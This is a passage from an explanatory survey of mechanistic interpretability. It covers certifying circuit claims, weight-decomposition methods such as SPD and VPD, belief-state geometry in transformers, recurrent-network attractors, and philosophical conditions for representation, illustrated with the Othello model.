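Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. GPT-2's prediction of ordinary next words had a congruity of 0.48 with its naming of parts of speech, higher than the average among the sorting procedures. Two of the Pythia models also resembled a GPT-2 model more than expected, for unclear reasons.

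The paper also proves limits on what similar activations can establish. In simplified form, one of them is

```
distance between two interpretations  ≤  spread of the first one's implementations

+ spread of the second one's implementations

+ difference in activations + error terms
```

"Spread" is the greatest distance between any two networks that implement the same interpretation. A vague interpretation fits very different networks, so its spread is large and similar activations prove little. In the extreme case, an interpretation that specifies only inputs and outputs fits every network that does the task. Conversely, a companion result shows that if the activations differ by more than the error terms, the interpretations must differ too.

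Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the changes used to make the variants determine the level at which the method compares networks. Someone still has to decide which changes leave the algorithm the same, which is part of the original question.

### The cost of certifying a claim

Even a modest claim about a circuit rests on a limited number of interventions. In the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out how many a claim requires. One of their examples is a set of 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, trained to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

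To find which units hold this information, the researchers let a network read three digits, replaced some units' activations with those produced by three other digits, and let it read three more. Suppose the network reads 101, the replacements come from 100, and the last three digits are 010. Together, 101 and 010 contain three ones, so the network would normally answer "odd". If the replaced units hold the information, the network continues as if it had read 100 first, and answers "even" because 100 and 010 contain two ones.

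For each network, the researchers found the smallest set of units for which this worked more than 90% of the time. The set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

These differences don't prove that the networks use different algorithms. A network can store the same odd-or-even value in two units or in three. The sizes also depend on the 90% threshold. In one network, the size dropped from four to three during training when the best set of three passed that threshold, while accuracy stayed at 100%.

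For a claim such as "at most two units suffice", He and colleagues define a certificate as a rule for stopping the experiment and asserting the claim. The rule may assert a false claim with a probability of at most α. Any such rule that is sure to assert the claim eventually when it is true needs, on average, at least

```
log(1/α) / D*     interventions
```

D* measures how much information the best choice of interventions gives, on average per intervention, for telling the actual network apart from the most similar network in which the claim is false. With α = 0.05, the natural logarithm log(1/α) is about 3, so if D* is 0.01, the experiment needs about 300 interventions.

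For a claim that one particular set of units succeeds more than 90% of the time, the most similar network that makes it false succeeds exactly 90% of the time. If the true success rate is q, then

```
D* = q · log(q/0.9) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/0.1)
```

| True success rate | D* | Interventions needed when α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.071 | about 42 |
| 94% | 0.010 | about 290 |
| 91% | 0.0006 | about 5,200 |

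The minimum number of interventions a claim needs rises roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap requires about four times as many. The researchers' own audits of circuit claims took 3.5 to 19 times that minimum.

If D* is 0, no number of trials can distinguish the descriptions. The preprint describes a recurrent network and a simple chain of units that, at a particular delay, have the same output probabilities for every input. Experiments that only set the input and read the output at that delay cannot tell them apart. Recording one internal unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

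The wording of a claim also affects how much work it takes to prove. Proving "at most two heads suffice" requires finding only one pair of attention heads that works, but proving "no smaller set suffices" requires ruling out every smaller set. In language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. The researchers registered 223 claims in advance about how many heads suffice and certified 220 of them.

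A certificate like this protects well against chance. When the researchers instead estimated success rates from 100 prompts and accepted every claim whose estimate cleared the threshold, they accepted 38% of the claims whose true rate was half a percentage point too low. But certifying a claim about a circuit doesn't show that only one algorithm fits it. Other sets of units of the same size may work too, and the certified set may be open to several interpretations. Even certifying the set's exact size doesn't show how its units update the value they hold.

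### Three ways to respond

Researchers who think a good explanation must be unique can set a stricter standard. Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest explanation, the obvious approach, didn't single one out in their experiments. They also question whether one extra neuron is enough reason to dismiss a completely different account. They make a more promising suggestion, that an explanation should account for the whole network and give causal grounds for whatever it leaves out. Swaps like the one that separates the two readings of the XOR circuit would also rule out some candidates.

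When a network has two routes that do the same job, no standard can narrow the description to a single circuit. The correct description includes both routes, and a search for "the" circuit has to leave one out. Méloux and colleagues also point to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian terms with identical predictions. Networks may likewise have several descriptions that make the same predictions.

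Others may accept several descriptions and choose among them by purpose, much as Williams and colleagues would when dividing a network into parts. The XOR circuit's two readings are equally good for predicting its answers, but at most one is right about what happens after someone edits neuron d. This approach works as long as researchers state the purpose before they choose the description. Otherwise they can defend any description by finding a purpose it serves.

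The most cautious option is to claim only what all valid descriptions share. For the XOR circuit, one shared claim is that the first layer registers "both" and "neither". *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* proves a more general result of this kind for methods that can identify a block of coordinates but not the individual coordinates inside it. Changing the coordinates within each block, or reordering the blocks, preserves every constructive abstraction built on whole blocks, as long as researchers track which block stands for which concept.

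Mixing information between blocks carries no such guarantee. Suppose two variables, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1, and someone re-expresses them as

```
y1 = 1 if x1 and x2 differ, else 0
y2 = x2
```

No information is lost, but no single coordinate holds x1 any more, so setting x1 to 0 now means making y1 equal to y2. Researchers who know only the blocks can therefore make claims about replacing a whole block, but they shouldn't attach a meaning to one coordinate inside it.

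Keeping only the connections that circuits share can also leave too little. In the largest Pythia model, the connections present in all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while those present in at least three kept nearly all of it. Different circuits can do the same job through different connections, which a list of shared connections misses, so it is better to look for shared functions. All 25 attention heads in that model with the attention pattern typical of copying belonged to the shared part. This supports a claim about how the model copies, even though the full set of connections varies.

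What the valid descriptions share also depends on which descriptions researchers allow. If they allow every invertible mapping, then by the triviality theorem the descriptions share little beyond the network's inputs and outputs. If they state a class of mappings and a set of interventions, the cautious option of claiming only what the valid descriptions share seems the best default. A claim that some small set of units suffices already fits this approach, because it stays true even if researchers find a second such set.

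## Describing weights, probabilities and dynamics instead of procedures

To test an algorithm or a causal model, researchers look for its intermediate quantities among a network's activations. They can also split the weights that produce the activations into parts, compare the activations with the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign, or follow how the activations change over time. These approaches help when nobody has a good guess about the network's steps, because they don't require a list of steps in advance.

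### Splitting the weights into parts

Here is an invented layer with three inputs and two neurons. Each column holds the weights from one input:

```
W = |  1   −0.50   −0.50 |
    |  0    0.87   −0.87 |
```

If only the second input is active, with a value of 1, the activations are (−0.50, 0.87) and the other two columns have no effect. We can write W as the sum of three matrices, each keeping one column of W and replacing the others with zeros. When a single input is active, only the matrix for that input contributes to the output. Each matrix has rank one, which means that it measures how much of one pattern is present in the input and adds a proportional amount of another pattern to the output. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one parts, would give only two parts here because the layer has only two neurons.

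Many other sets of matrices also add up to W, so a method for splitting weights needs a reason to prefer one set. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, propose three requirements. The parts should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any given input, and each part should be as simple as possible. These requirements come from the minimum description length principle, under which the best description of the data is the shortest one.

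The parts need not match neurons or layers. Braun and colleagues imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, and they would count all of these weights as one part. Removing that part should change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact and make no difference on other inputs.

Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), starts with a set of candidate parts, each as large as the whole network. For each batch of inputs, it uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output, and then runs the network with only the k highest-ranked parts. Training adjusts the parts to reduce three losses:

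```
faithfulness = average of (original weight − sum of the parts' weights)²
minimality   = gap between the network's output and the output of the top k parts
simplicity   = sum of (singular values)^p over the active parts, with 0 < p < 1
```

A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it transmits each of its independent patterns. A rank-one matrix has only one nonzero singular value, so the third loss favours parts that handle few patterns.

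Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks where they had good candidates for the correct parts. One kind of network compresses 5 inputs into 2 neurons, or 40 inputs into 10, and then reconstructs them, much like the invented layer. APD found parts that pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were 6% to 11% too small. Another kind uses 50 shared neurons to approximate 100 functions, one for each input. APD found a part for each function. The output usually changed little when the researchers removed half of the parts but kept those for the active inputs, while removing the parts for the active inputs caused a large error. Some parts also partly computed a second function, and this happened more often when the 50 neurons were divided between two layers.

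### Random removal

APD needs a lot of memory, requires someone to choose k, and relies on gradient estimates that can be badly wrong. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a cheaper method, SPD, which splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts. A second, smaller network learns to predict each part's causal importance on the current input, a number g between 0 and 1. The program then multiplies each part by a random mask:

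```
mask = g + (1 − g)·r,     with r random between 0 and 1
```

A part with an importance of 1 always stays whole. A part with an importance of 0 may shrink by any amount or disappear, and the output should stay the same. One loss penalises changes in the output and another penalises high importance, so a part should get a high value only if the output depends on it.

Random masks catch a mistake that simpler tests miss. Suppose one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. A test that removes all the supposedly unused parts together would count both as unused, because removing both leaves the output unchanged. Random masks will sometimes remove most of one part and little of the other, which shifts the output by nearly 3.

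SPD recovered the parts of the squeezing networks at almost exactly the right size. But its results differed from APD's on the network that computes 100 functions. Both methods split the neurons' input weights by function. For the output weights, APD found about 100 parts, while SPD found a single block of rank 50 that the network uses on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and APD used a poor value of k.

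SPD's answer also depends on one of its settings, the penalty on importance. When the researchers increased this penalty too far, the single block broke into roughly one part per function, but the output became less accurate, which is a reason to prefer the single block. Still, the researchers had not known which answer to expect, even in a network with 50 neurons and a task they had designed themselves.

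### Parameter decomposition in language models

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied SPD to a two-layer transformer and to GPT-2 small. For GPT-2 small, it used only two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. The paper warns that when a decomposition covers so little of a model's behaviour, training can turn the unused parts into a new way of doing the task, so the result no longer describes the original model.

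In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer transformer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on ordinary text. They left out only the weights that convert words into activations and back. Their method, VPD, adds a gradient-based search for masks that change the output as much as possible by shrinking parts that should be unimportant. It then trains the parts so that these masks change the output less. VPD also penalises parts that are important on many inputs, because a rank-one part can otherwise combine two unrelated jobs.

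The decomposition had room for 38,912 parts but used about 10,000. On average, 205 of them had some importance at a given position in a text. Many were easy to label. In one attention layer, a part that responds to the word "it" interacts with another that responds to forms of "to be", and together they detect phrases such as "it is". Another pair makes the model attend to recent words. Removing this pair's contribution destroyed that attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong, so describing each head separately would have divided one mechanism into several.

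The number of parts also seems to reflect the model more than the researchers' settings. When they varied the available room from half to four times the original, the number of parts active at least once per million words or word pieces stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, in transcoders, which replace a layer with a much wider one where few units are active at once, the number of active units grew roughly in proportion to the available room.

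The description is still some way from exact. The original model's average prediction loss was 2.71. The decomposed model's was 2.72 with all its parts unmasked, but 2.94 with only the parts that had any importance. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The decomposition also held up only against a weak search for damaging masks. The damage, measured by KL divergence (0 when two sets of probabilities are identical), was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. So some combinations of unimportant parts can't be removed without serious damage, although removing random combinations does much less harm.

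Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should survive every such search, because a search can add up tiny effects from parts that hardly matter. They have no firm rule for how much it should survive, but they suggest considering which removals someone might actually perform when studying or editing the model.

The search for damaging masks makes a large difference to explanations of single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for a small set of parts that keeps this prediction, first without the search and then with it. They tested each set by switching the other parts off, by restoring them in random amounts, and by restoring them in the amounts that did the most damage:

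| Parts in the set | Others off | Others random | Others most damaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

One route through the six parts carries the information that a princess is female to the next position, and another detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. The six parts are enough to produce "her", but they don't suppress other routes in the model that favour other words. Someone who saw only the first two columns of results would probably think the explanation was complete. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have the same weakness, because researchers usually find them without such a search.

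A similar set of six parts produces "his" after "The prince lost". That set also produces "his" when run on the princess sentence, which suggests that the model defaults to "his" unless something contradicts it. The larger sets are harder to summarise, and the researchers did not try to explain all 150 parts.

Someone who knows what a part of a model does should be able to edit the model by hand. The researchers chose a part that was active after the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed what it writes so that the model would predict a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. They compared the edit with LoRA, a common method that trains a small change to the weights. LoRA had fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples, both near emoticons and in text generally, but when trained on 10 it did better only near emoticons and worse in text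 generally. The researchers acknowledge they picked a favourable case.

### Whether the method works on larger models

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that a matrix's weights alone don't show which of its possible parts the model uses. Their method, ASPD, links each part to a feature of the activations. A part is active when its feature is present, and the active parts must together reproduce the matrix's output.

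The comparison covered one matrix in each of three models. A language model was given four texts on which one part was active and one text on which a different part was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. ASPD scored between 57% and 68%. VPD scored 37% on GPT-2 small, but only 20% on Gemma-2-2B and 22% on Qwen-3-8B, which are much larger. Removing ASPD's parts also had more specific effects. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the ASPD parts linked to one feature was 6.7 times as specific to that feature as removing random parts, while the ratio for VPD was 0.9.

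The inventors ran these comparisons themselves, and other researchers might get better results from VPD on the same models. But VPD stayed near chance in the larger models even under a more favourable definition of when a part is active. Its success on a four-layer model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on large ones.

ASPD scores better but supports a weaker claim about the weights. Cao and colleagues leave out two of VPD's requirements, one on the weights themselves and one on surviving removals, because adding them gave mixed or worse results. ASPD's parts must reproduce what a matrix does on the training text, but they could do this without adding up to the matrix. They may be easier to label and edit but less reliable for predicting what happens on unusual inputs.

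All of these methods also list the parts without fully explaining the calculation. Bushnaq and colleagues trace how strongly one part influences another on a given sentence, but the trace doesn't show how that influence would change on a different sentence. They also lack a general measure of how simple a part is, and treat the number of patterns and the frequency of use as substitutes.

### The beliefs of an ideal observer

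Probabilistic descriptions start from what a network would need to keep track of to predict well. Suppose a machine has two hidden states, A and B, and emits a 1 or a 0 at each step. State A emits 1 with probability 0.9, and state B with probability 0.2. If both states are equally likely at first, seeing a 1 makes A more likely:

```
P(A after seeing 1) = 0.5·0.9 / (0.5·0.9 + 0.5·0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82
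```

This calculation is Bayes' theorem. An ideal observer is a procedure that repeats it after every symbol, and its current probabilities for the hidden states are its belief state. If the machine never changes state, the order of the symbols doesn't matter. If it has a 10% chance of switching between symbols, recent symbols count for more:

| Symbols seen | P(A) if the state is fixed | P(A) if the state can switch |
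|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1, then 0 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 0, then 1 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

A network that only counted the ones would make the same prediction for the last two rows, which would show that it wasn't following the ideal observer when the state can switch.

With three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Every possible sequence of symbols leads to a point, and for certain machines these points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Different points can give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later symbols. A network trained to predict only the next symbol might therefore keep less information than the full belief.

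Adam Shai and colleagues tested this in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024). They trained transformers on sequences of symbols from machines they had specified, without giving them the machines' hidden states or the ideal observer's beliefs. They calculated the fractal that those beliefs would form and recorded the residual stream at every position. A linear projection of the final residual stream onto a plane closely resembled the predicted fractal.

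This is an unusually specific prediction to make before looking inside a network. Most tests of a causal model involve one or two variables with a few values each, while this one involves the relative positions of a very large number of points. But Shai and colleagues fitted the projection to the beliefs, as one fits a probe, so the good fit doesn't show that the network uses those beliefs. Replacing one belief with another and checking the network's later predictions would be a more direct test.

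The description also gives little information about the steps of the computation. An exact observer updates its belief one symbol at a time, but a transformer's attention layer combines contributions from all the earlier positions at once. When the hidden state is fixed, addition is enough: each 1 adds 1.50 to the logarithm of the odds in favour of A, and each 0 subtracts 2.08. When the state can switch, older symbols have to count for less, by an amount that depends on the other symbols, so simple addition is only approximate. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Piotrowski et al., 2025) concludes from a study of small transformers that attention carries out a partial, parallel version of the update, which later layers refine.

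The idea is harder to apply to ordinary language models. Shai and colleagues could calculate the ideal beliefs because they had written the machines. Nobody knows the hidden states that produce English, so nobody can calculate where the points should lie.

### Fixed points and attractors

The belief changes with each symbol, so it can also be described as a moving point. Dynamical descriptions treat the activations themselves as a moving point. They suit recurrent networks best, because these networks apply the same weights at every step to a new input and their own previous activations.

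A single made-up neuron shows the main ideas. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1:

```
new x = tanh(2·x + input)
```

With no input, x has three fixed points, 0.96, 0 and −0.96, where its value doesn't change. Starting from 0.5, x moves to 0.76, then 0.91, and soon settles at 0.96. The points 0.96 and −0.96 are attractors, because x moves towards them from nearby. The point 0 is unstable, because x moves away from it after any small disturbance.

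The neuron can therefore store one of two values. If x is 0.96, an input of −3 for one step lowers x to −0.80, and x then settles at −0.96. A weaker input of −1 lowers x only to 0.72, and x then returns to 0.96. The attractors explain why the memory lasts and why small disturbances don't erase it.

David Sussillo and Omri Barak studied a larger version in *Opening the Black Box* (2013). They trained a recurrent network with three inputs and three outputs, in which each output had to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input. They then searched numerically for fixed points, where the network's activations would hardly change from one step to the next. They found eight attractors, one for each combination of the three signs, and other fixed points between them called saddles. A saddle draws activations in from most directions but pushes them away along one or a few. A pulse moves the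 activations past a saddle, and they settle at a new attractor.

Near a fixed point, a linear formula approximates the network well, so a few of these formulas can replace thousands of weights in those regions. They predict how quickly the network recovers from a disturbance and in which direction it is most easily pushed. The approximation gets worse farther from the fixed point, and a network that constantly receives strong inputs may spend little time near any fixed point.

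Only some of this carries over to transformers. An ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer and stops after the last one, so its layers don't repeat a single rule that could have a fixed point. Researchers can still follow the residual stream from layer to layer and measure whether a small change grows or shrinks. Designs that run the same layer repeatedly can have fixed points in the strict sense. When a language model writes text, each new word becomes part of the next input, but the text keeps growing, so the model doesn't return to exactly the same state. A phrase that the model keeps repeating may be the nearest equivalent to an attractor.

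### Rewriting these descriptions as causal models

Descriptions of weights, probabilities and dynamics can all be turned into causal models, so they compete with causal models only when they predict different results for the same intervention. Turning them into causal models can still add a test or lose information.

For weight parts, the translation is exact. Each part gets a variable for the amount of its pattern in the input, and the layer's output is the sum of the patterns that the parts write, each multiplied by its amount. Researchers can then run interchange interventions on one part's amount, which is a finer test than shrinking or removing the part. But the causal model has about 10,000 variables at every position in the text, because a single model for all inputs has to include every part. The original description is short because only about 205 parts matter at a given position,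 and these differ from one position to the next.

Translating the fractal of beliefs into a causal model requires choosing what each belief depends on, which the fractal doesn't specify. In one model, each belief depends on the previous belief and the latest symbol. In another, it depends directly on all the symbols so far. Both models give the same beliefs in every ordinary run, but replacing the belief at one position changes all later beliefs in the first model and none in the second. The second model might fit a transformer better, because a transformer can go back to the earlier symbols, while a recurrent network has to carry its belief forward.

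The causal model can leave out why the rule for updating beliefs is a good one. A table of updates would predict the same results as Bayes' theorem, but only the theorem explains why a network trained to predict those symbols should have learned these updates, or what it should learn if the machine switched states more often.

A description of the single neuron's dynamics can leave out information needed to predict its behavior. An obvious causal model has one variable for the remembered sign, which changes after a strong opposite input and otherwise stays the same. It correctly predicts that one input of −1 leaves the memory at 0.96. But three such inputs in a row move x to 0.72, then 0.42, then −0.16, after which x settles at −0.96, while the model wrongly predicts that the sign stays positive. If several quiet steps separate the three inputs, x recovers each time and the prediction is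 right.

A causal model with the exact value of x as its variable avoids this error, but it is just the neuron's equation. The attractors are facts about what happens when that equation runs many times, not extra variables in the model, and someone still has to work them out. The dynamical description is therefore more useful for questions about stability, while the two-value model is a good summary when strong inputs are rare and weak ones are far apart.

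### Explaining a network by its training

All of these descriptions take the trained weights as given. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue for a theory of how training produces them. They call it learning mechanics, because training moves a network through the space of possible weights much as forces move an object through space. The rule for this movement is known exactly:

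```
new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss
```

Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity. Anyone can record every weight at every step, but the weights affect one another in complicated ways, and the data have no simple description. As evidence that a theory is possible, they cite simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, limiting cases such as infinitely wide layers, and simple laws that relate a network's performance to its size and data. They also cite progress in separating the effects of training settings, and patterns that recur across very different networks.

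One of their examples of a solvable case is a deep linear network, which has several layers but no non-linear functions. The smallest version multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Suppose the right answer is the input itself, so a·b should be 1. If both weights start at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.1, training on an input of 1 with half the squared error as the loss gives:

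| Training step | 0 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a·b | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.93 |

For the first 30 steps almost nothing seems to happen, and then the network learns most of the task in about 20 steps. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the weights grow slowly while both are small. The later jump can happen without any change in the data or in how the network solves the task.

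The example also shows how training can favour one solution among many. The weights 2 and 0.5 would do the task just as well as 1 and 1, but two weights that start equal stay equal, so training leads to 1 and 1. Someone who knew the starting weights could predict which pair the network has, even though both pairs give the same outputs. Explanations of this kind might eventually show why networks with one design learn the clock procedure for modular addition and networks with another design learn the pizza procedure.

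That remains a hope. Learning mechanics mostly aims to describe coarse statistics and average behaviour, not the steps inside a particular network. Simon and colleagues expect it to complement mechanistic interpretability as physics complements biology. They also expect it to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, where researchers have so far identified mechanisms most completely.

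## What each description supports about representation and understanding

In machine learning, "representation" often means any set of activations between the input and the output, so every network has representations by definition. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more narrowly for an internal state that stands for something and guides behaviour because it stands for that thing. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers who talk about a network's "features" often fail to distinguish vehicle from content. The vehicle is the internal state itself, such as a direction in a layer's activations, and the content is what the state is about, such as a bridge or grammatical number. Algorithms, heuristics and causal models describe vehicles and their effects on one another, so claims about content need further support.

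### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for activations to represent a property: the activations carry information about the property, the network uses that information to do its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Harding takes these conditions from existing philosophy and treats them as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition.

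We can apply them to "the second pair is the same" in the handmade equality network, where the neurons h3 and h4 are both 0 exactly when the second pair matches. The usual measure of information is mutual information:

```
I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X given Y)
```

H(X) is the average uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X given Y) is the average uncertainty that remains when Y is known. If the items are zeros and ones, all equally likely, the second pair matches half the time, so the uncertainty about whether it matches is 1 bit. Knowing both h3 and h4 removes all of that uncertainty, so together they carry 1 bit of information about the match. When h3 is 1 the pair always differs, but when h3 is 0 it matches two times out of three. Knowing only h3 therefore leaves 0.69 bits of uncertainty on average, so h3 alone carries 0.31 bits.

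Information is easy to find. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age whether or not anything uses it. Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that the measure is also symmetrical. The age carries as much information about the rings as the rings do about the age, but nobody would say that the age represents the rings.

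Interchange interventions provide evidence that a network uses a representation. Replacing h3 and h4 with their values from another input changed the network's answer just as changing the second pair would. Use is harder to establish in a trained network because the same activations carry information about many properties. Harding imagines BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and preferring "waves" to "wave". An intervention that erases information about whether each noun is singular might also damage information about sentence structure, and either loss could make the answer wrong. Harding therefore requires an intervention that leaves other information intact and makes the predictions of every plausible probe for the property less certain. The requirement covers every plausible probe because nobody knows how later layers extract the information.

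Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example of error in which the second pair is two faces. If both faces are smiling but someone sets the variable B2 to 0, B2 misrepresents the faces and the final answer is wrong.

A network can give a wrong answer even when its representations are correct. The handmade network wrongly answers False on (300, 0, 1, 0), although it correctly registers both pairs as different. The mistake comes later, when it compares the sizes of the two differences. Someone who knew only the inputs and outputs could not tell whether the network had made this mistake or misjudged a pair.

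### When a mistake counts as a misrepresentation

It is harder to say when a network misrepresents something without anyone intervening. Suppose there are ten kinds of item, coded 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8, with the last coded 8.2. We can change two neurons of the handmade network so that they ignore small differences:

```
h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4 − 0.5)     h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3 − 0.5)
```

On (3, 3, 8, 8.2), h3 and h4 are both 0, as they are for a matching pair, so the network wrongly answers True. It makes this mistake only when the second pair consists of 8 and 8.2, in either order, so it is right on 98% of inputs. Two causal models differ in their rule for B2:

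```
Simple model:   B2 = 1 if A3 and A4 are the same kind, else 0
Exact model:    B2 = 1 if A3 and A4 are the same kind, or are 8 and 8.2, else 0
```

| Second pair | h3, h4 | Content under the simple model | Content under the exact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8 | 0, 0 | "Same": true | "Same, or 8 and 8.2": true |
| 3, 5 | 0, 1.5 | "Different": true | "Different, and not 8 and 8.2": true |
| 8, 8.2 | 0, 0 | "Same": false | "Same, or 8 and 8.2": true |

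The exact model agrees with the network everywhere, so strictly speaking it is the model the network implements. But because it copies the network's mistakes, h3 and h4 cannot be wrong about anything under this model. Anyone who calls the last case a misrepresentation must therefore prefer the simpler, less exact model. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this and suggest simplicity, prediction and correction as possible grounds for the preference.

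Simplicity doesn't help much here, because which model looks simpler depends on whether we describe the items by kind or by code. The exact model looks longer because it lists an exception, but we could write its rule as "B2 = 1 if the codes differ by at most 0.5", which is about as short as "if the codes are equal".

The exact model even predicts better than the simple one, at least in the version with the margin. If someone adds an eleventh kind of item coded 3.3, that version correctly predicts that the network will confuse it with 3, and the simple model does not. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest only that a general habit of choosing simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions, which one network can't refute. The habit would presumably improve predictions where a network's exceptions are isolated quirks that disappear with further training.

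Correction is the best of the three grounds. If a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and changes the network to reduce it, the simple model describes what the network is moving towards. Training does this whenever 8 and 8.2 have different labels. If they had the same label, a network with the same weights would be making no mistake. The standard of correctness comes from the task, so studying the weights alone can't reveal it.

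Harding accepts that representation is relative to a task and specifies the task in advance. Choosing the task is awkward for language models because developers first train them to predict text and then tune them for other purposes. A model that completes a sentence with a popular misconception may be predicting text correctly but failing at what it was tuned to do.

Yetman does not include error in the conditions for representation. On this account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour. Yetman presents these conditions as sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary. The argument against requiring error is that accuracy alone does not explain success or failure. For example,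 a driver who consistently reads an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will consistently get lost, while a driver who uses only highways can rely on a map that is wrong about everything else.

That seems right, but the second map is "wrong about everything except the highways" only because maps can be wrong. The example shows that an error need not cause a failure, but not that a state could represent something without any possibility of error. The disagreement matters in practice because, under Yetman's conditions, the altered network could represent "same, or 8 and 8.2" without anyone having to decide what it ought to represent.

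### The board inside an Othello model

The best-known test of these ideas on a trained network uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who owns a square.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules. Its moves were legal up to 99.99% of the time. When they removed a quarter of the possible games from the training data and tested the model on the full range, its moves were still legal 99.98% of the time. Yetman cites this result against the view that language models are look-up tables, because a table has no entry for a sequence it never stored.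 The result is good evidence that the model is not a table of whole games, but a set of partial rules could also handle new sequences.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the owner of each square from the model's activations. Linear probes made many errors, but non-linear probes had an error rate of only 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activations to encode a different board, the model's moves were legal on the altered board.

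*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a sceptical reply. A climate model has no variable for jet streams, and nobody would say it understands them, yet a suitable classifier could find them in its numbers. Likewise, a non-linear probe might find a board state that the Othello model does not represent in any useful sense.

Later in 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes work almost perfectly if they look for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A little algebra shows how the choice of labels can matter so much:

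```
owner  = 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move, else −1
turn   = 1 if black is about to move, else −1
colour = owner · turn      (1 means black, −1 means white)
```

Suppose the model stores the owner and the turn along two directions. A linear probe for colour computes a·owner + b·turn + c, which should be positive for black and negative for white. Black discs occur when owner and turn are both 1 or both −1. The results for those two cases add up to 2c, so c must be positive. White discs occur in the other two cases, whose results also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. Since c can't be both, no linear probe for colour can work, but a probe for the owner needs only one direction. As with modular multiplication, the difficulty came from the variable the researchers chose.

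Beckmann and Queloz answer the sceptic partly by pointing to the success of linear probes. They also point out that the directions for neighbouring squares lie near each other, in an arrangement like the board itself. This second piece of evidence is weaker, because Li and colleagues found a fainter version of the pattern even in probes trained on random projections of the moves, and Beckmann and Queloz did not test whether the model uses the arrangement.

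The interventions are the most convincing answer because they meet the condition of use. Edits to different squares made different sets of moves legal, and the model's choices changed to match. This is more naturally explained if the model ordinarily uses the encoded board than if the edited directions, like parasite features, can steer its output but play no part in ordinary runs. The rules of Othello also supply a standard by which an encoded board can be wrong. All three of Harding's conditions therefore have some support, at least for most of a game. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that the model seemed to rely less on its encoded board in the last few moves, perhaps because simpler cues were enough by then.

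### Local rules and legal moves

In 2024, a group led by the researcher who writes as jylin04 described the computations in an Othello model as a bag of heuristics. An invented pair of rules shows how such a bag might work:

```
If the last move was C4, D4 was the opponent's and E4 was the mover's own, D4 changes owner.
If C4 is empty, D4 is yours and E4 is mine, C4 is a legal move.
```

Each rule concerns a few squares in one line, so a model would need a great many rules to cover every square, direction and length of line. None of them has to state the general rule for trapping discs. But the first rule updates the owner of D4 and the second uses that information, so the model could use heuristics to compute the board correctly.

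Yetman makes a similar point about approximate look-up. A translator that has stored "kitten" might translate the new word "kitty" by noticing that both contain the letter pairs "ki", "it" and "tt", but it still has to represent those pairs. Finding heuristics in a network therefore doesn't show that the network lacks representations, though it may change our view of what the network represents.

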